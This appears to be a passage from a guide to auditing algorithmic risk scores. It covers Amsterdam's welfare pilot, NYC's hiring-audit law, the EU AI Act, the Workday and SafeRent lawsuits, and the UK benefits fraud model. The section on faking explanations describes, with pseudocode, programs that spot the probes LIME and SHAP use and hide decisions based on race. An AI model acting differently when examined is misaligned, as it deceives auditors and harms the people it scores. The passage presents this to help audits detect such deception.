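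The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but this doesn't explain the result for women. The repaired model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in the tests, but it wrongly flagged women more often in the pilot. Either the applicants had changed, or staff judged the applications differently, or the difference was due to chance.

Chance could plausibly explain the gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would run from 0.9 to 1.6, which includes 1, or no difference. If it wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men and 24.4 percent of the women, the interval would just exclude 1.

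The subjective label could also have contributed. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided the application didn't deserve an investigation, so a change in their standards would look like a change in the model. The pilot's errors fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' had, which would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it.

#### Two lessons from Amsterdam

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, concluded that the city had used every recommended tool on a fundamentally bad idea. He had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, and he questioned whether a government may judge people by predictions from past behaviour at all. In March 2022, the city's council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

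Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that ending the pilot meant returning to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold programs to a higher standard than caseworkers.

The pilot tested one repair, for one attribute, with a badly set threshold and too few people to measure the gaps well, so it doesn't prove that fair scoring is impossible. But de Koning's side had no evidence that another year would have helped, and no one had shown that the model was better than the caseworkers. Even a small gap is unjustified if the score has no clear benefit. The city therefore had good reason to stop, but much less reason to leave the caseworkers' bias alone. De Zwart's objection to judging people by such predictions is about what governments should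 do, so no further test could settle it.

### A plan for the retest

1. **Set the conditions for passing before the repair.** Write down the main measure, the largest acceptable gap, the minimum performance and what will happen if the model fails. Include the process the score would replace, measured in the same way.
2. **Keep some records untouched.** Use one set to train, a second to choose among versions and a third to test the winner. Save the division and the random seeds. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce its own division into training and test data.
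3. **Repeat every earlier test.** Run the flip tests and group comparisons for all groups and the most important combinations, not only for the group the repair was meant to help.
4. **Check the labels.** Have two investigators judge some of the same cases separately, without knowing the score or each other's answer. If they often disagree, improve the label before training another model.
5. **Recalculate the threshold.** Use a random sample of recent applications, because past investigations contain too many problem cases.
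6. **Run the model without acting on it.** Let caseworkers decide as usual while the model scores the same applications in the background. In Amsterdam's pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.
7. **Include enough people.** To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 12.2 percent, the test needs about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many applications as Amsterdam's pilot. If that would take years, the organisation can combine several periods or accept that it can detect only larger gaps.
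8. **Introduce the score gradually and keep checking a random sample.** Repeat the comparison after every retraining and whenever the rules or the applicants change. Give a named person the power to switch the model off if a gap exceeds the limit from step 1.

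## Judging an audit: what the law asks and how audits fail

Readers of a finished audit usually can't repeat it, so they have to judge it from what the auditor wrote down. Legal compliance is a weak guide, because audit laws mostly require organisations to test and report, not to reach a particular result.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. They must get a yearly audit from an independent auditor, publish the impact ratios on a website and tell applicants about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

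The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it, although a rejected applicant could then use the figure in court. The audits also cover only race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out, so they don't measure bias by age or disability.

The city's rules also affect what an audit can find. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Then 54 percent of the higher-scoring group and 46 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews the top 10 percent of applicants, it invites 11.7 percent of the first group and 8.3 percent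 of the second, a ratio of 0.70. A reader should check whether the audit used the employer's threshold.

### The EU AI Act

The Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. It does not cover risk scores in general. It probably doesn't apply to a benefits agency that predicts overpayments from benefit records, but it might apply to a housing office that turned families away because of their children's school absences.

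Most of the scores discussed so far belong instead on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes job applications, credit and public benefits. Providers of such systems will have to examine their training data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, organisations must still comply with the discrimination and data-protection laws that applied to the Dutch cases.

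### The US federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported the plaintiff in the Workday case, citing its own guidance on AI and unequal effects. The EEOC later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

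The order changed what agencies pursue but left the statutes unchanged. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't remove it, so applicants can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips predicted in May 2025 that federal agencies would bring few or no new disparate-impact cases, and that state agencies and private groups would bring more.

State laws have also become stricter. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool. The state's human-rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing but doesn't have to, according to Mills.

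#### The force of the four-fifths rule

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination, and an employer can still be found liable with a ratio above it.

The four-fifths ratio ignores the number of people. Suppose an employer invites 50 percent of 10,000 men and 42 percent of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, but the gap is more than 11 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. If another employer invites five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails, but inviting one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes. An audit that reports only "passed the four-fifths rule" omits the counts, which a court would want to know.

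### What courts examine

#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

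Workday sells software and was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to the software. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, where the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable because the spreadsheet only carries out the employer's criteria.

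In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Her order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), lists what they will have to prove:

- The group suffered a significant disparity.
- A specific practice is at issue.
- That practice caused the disparity.

An audit that only compares rates between groups addresses just the first point. The other two require knowing which feature affected whose score and what the result would have been without that feature.

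Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, and that some of the people suing were not qualified for every job. Lin replied that the system could be tested as a whole even if it had no discriminatory effect at some employers. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants seeking to stop the practice do not have to show that they would have got the job, though those seeking damages may have to.

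In June 2026 the judge ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its headquarters there. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Under the California law, a vendor is liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

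The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent much larger groups, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says it made none of the decisions, two different companies built the disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It says it sees no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

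The point about the expert is serious, since nobody can measure a disparity by age without knowing applicants' ages. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker, because such a lawsuit mostly attracts people whom employers keep rejecting, so their experiences can't show what the feature changed. A better test would compare the success of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the feature.

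Workday also says that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. A graduation year or a gap in employment could still act as a proxy for such a trait.

#### SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers sued the company in Massachusetts in 2022. They said the score relied heavily on credit history and gave no weight to the vouchers, through which the government pays much of the rent. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers, so the alleged flaws were a proxy for race (credit history) and a missing input (vouchers).

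SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge let the main housing claims proceed. In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years, in the cases the settlement covers, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for voucher users unless an independent organisation has validated the score for use with that group. The company admitted no wrongdoing, maintained that its scores were lawful and said it settled to avoid the cost of further litigation.

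The case was settled, so no court ruled on whether the score discriminated. Auditors can still learn from the case to check whether a score leaves out something that would count in one group's favour. They can't tell from a list of inputs alone, because the missing information isn't on it.

### Audits that nobody can read

Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits that New York City's law requires, and they found 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use scoring tools. The law also applies only if the tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can consider itself exempt if its managers play that role, according to Fisher Phillips. The employer makes that judgement itself, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Employers with poor ratios also have the most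 to lose by publishing, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The city agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

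A company can also cite its tests without showing them. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. In May 2026 the court ruled that Workday didn't have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that referring publicly to the tests did not waive that protection. The rule gives companies a reason to test, since a bad result won't automatically become evidence against them. But outsiders should give no weight to a test whose method and results they can't see.

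Access depends on contracts. Under the same ruling, Workday did not have to produce applicants' data because its contracts say that customers own it, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate rights to their own applicant data, scores and test results before they sign a contract.

#### The British benefit department

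Since 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a trained model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. Staff review the requests that the model rates riskiest. The department published a fairness analysis in July 2025, after campaigners had spent years asking for one (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

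The analysis found disparities by nationality and age. The model was more likely to refer foreign nationals than British nationals, but staff rejected the same share of referred requests in both groups. This pattern can result from different base rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. It can also result from biased reviewers, because a referral here counts as correct when staff reject the request. For people aged 35 and over, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. A higher base rate wouldn't normally produce that combination, so the evidence of unfairness by age is stronger. The department concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain and retest it.

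Age was the only legally protected trait that the department could fully test. Amnesty International told Parliament that the data systems did not allow tests for race or gender, and that the department might have built systems "untestable for discrimination". An auditor should state which traits were not tested, because readers can easily assume that a trait the report doesn't mention passed.

The department later published a transparency record for the model but withheld the contents of 17 fields, including how much data the model uses and who shares it. It argues that the details could help fraudsters. That may justify withholding the inputs and their weights, but it is harder to see how knowing the amount of data would help a fraudster.

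The published figures also help in judging whether the model's benefits justify the disparities. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. That is roughly 2,300 requests a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. The department says the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk and that other controls prevented much more fraud. It has not published the model's cost.

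### Averages that hide a gap

New York City's rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This gives larger samples, but the combined ratio may describe none of the employers. Suppose two employers use one screening tool:

| | Women invited | Men invited | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer P | 280 of 800 (35%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.70 |
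| Employer Q | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both employers | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 1.15 |

Both employers invite women less often than men, yet the tool appears to favour women in the combined figures. This happens because most of the women applied to P, which invites a larger share of its applicants. Either employer could publish the bottom row as its audit. A reader should look for the employer's own figures, or at least for a statement of how many of the applicants were its own.

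Merging ethnic groups has a similar effect. If an employer invites 50 percent of white, 55 percent of Asian and 35 percent of Black applicants, and equal numbers of Asian and Black people apply, a merged "minority" group has a rate of 45 percent, which is 0.90 of the white rate. When the groups are kept separate, the rate for Black applicants is 0.64 of the rate for Asian applicants, the most favoured group. The city's rules require separate figures for each ethnic group and each combination of ethnic group and sex, but the auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

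### Explanations that a program can fake

Some audits explain scores with SHAP or a similar tool called LIME. These tools change a record's inputs many times and observe how the score responds. Many of the altered records don't resemble any real person, and a program can learn to recognise them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built programs that worked like this:

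```
if looks_like_a_real_record:  decide by race
else:                         decide by a harmless input
```

They tried this on several datasets, including the COMPAS records. The programs discriminated against real people, but the explanations often listed the harmless input as the main reason. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

The experiment doesn't show that any organisation has done this, and an owner would have to cheat deliberately. But it limits what an explanation can prove when the program's owner has something to hide. The trick doesn't change the program's decisions on real records, so the auditor can still compare those decisions between groups. The auditor should also rescore some past cases to check that the program under audit is the one in use.

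### Audits that accept the purpose

An audit can measure everything correctly and still approve a score that nobody should use. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this risk "bias laundering" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, auditors test how well the program predicts it, and the choice then looks like a technical finding. Their example is the American health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness.

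They want every audit to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. Asking who bears the errors would change many audits of fraud scores, because an agency may count the staff hours it saves but not the time innocent people spend finding documents or waiting for money.

An auditor can fairly leave elected officials to decide whether to look for fraud in this way, but should still cover the subject in the audit. The auditor can report what the score predicts, how far that differs from the stated aim, and which alternatives the organisation tested.

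### "A human makes the decision"

Organisations often respond to a bad audit by saying that staff only use the score as advice. The British department says that "real people always make the final call", and the Swedish and French agencies made similar arguments. Michigan's MiDAS, by contrast, accused people and demanded repayment with 400 percent penalties without any human involvement, according to Gilman. Even when staff review a biased score, whether they correct it depends on how they carry out the review.

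*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studies recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. They discussed each report before looking at the score. The transcripts cover 207 reports.

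The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. They never questioned a score that matched their decision and usually explained away one that didn't, for example by saying that the program gave too much weight to old records. They chose not to investigate some reports with a score of 19. A score changed the outcome in only two cases, and both times a high score (16 and 20) made the team more cautious.

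The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions, but the margin of error is wide. On their figures, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. The study also covers only one county, soon after the tool's introduction, and the teams knew researchers were recording them. Deciding before they saw the score probably helped the teams resist its influence.

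Scores have had more influence elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Foster placements rose for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. The trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that in another child-welfare agency, less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Human review can therefore weaken as experienced staff leave, even if the program and the rules stay the same.

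These studies support part of the defence, since caseworkers do overrule scores. But scores seem to matter most when they are extreme, and those are the scores that fraud programs flag. Workers who saw no reason to question a score that confirmed their opinion would also do little to correct a bias in the score if they shared it.

Even a perfect reviewer can't correct unequal selection. Suppose there are 1,000 foreign and 1,000 British claimants, and 100 in each group commit fraud. A program flags 200 foreign and 100 British claimants for review, and half the flags in each group are right. The reviewer clears every innocent person, but the agency has still investigated 100 innocent foreigners and 50 innocent British people. It has also caught every foreign fraudster but only half of the British ones, because the program didn't flag the other 50.

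With a different British benefits model, the agency limits the score's influence by giving reviewers a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases without showing them the scores. After a three-year investigation, the campaign group Foxglove could not show that the model affected the outcome of anyone's review, as it reports in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*.

An organisation that relies on human review should publish how often staff overrule the program, broken down by group and by score. If staff approve nearly every flag within a minute or two, an auditor should treat the program's output as the decision.

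### A checklist for reading an audit

| Item | What the audit should state | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision, the version of the program, the period, the threshold, and what staff do with the score | It tests the score at the median, but the organisation acts on the top 10 percent |
| Access | Whether the auditor had the code, the model, real records and true outcomes, and what the owner refused | The owner chose the data, or the findings are secret |
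| Groups | Results and counts for each group and the main combinations, with untested traits listed | Merged groups, several employers in one figure, or no mention of age or disability |
| Measure and reason | Which measure decides the result, who chose it and why it suits the harm | Only the four-fifths rule, or a measure chosen after the results came in |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for every gap, and the smallest gap the test could have found | "No significant difference" from a few hundred people |
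| Retest date | When the next test is due, and which changes to the program or the applicants would bring it forward | The program has been retrained since the audit |
| Who paid | Who hired the auditor, who could edit the report, and whether the auditor sells the owner anything else | The owner could stop publication |
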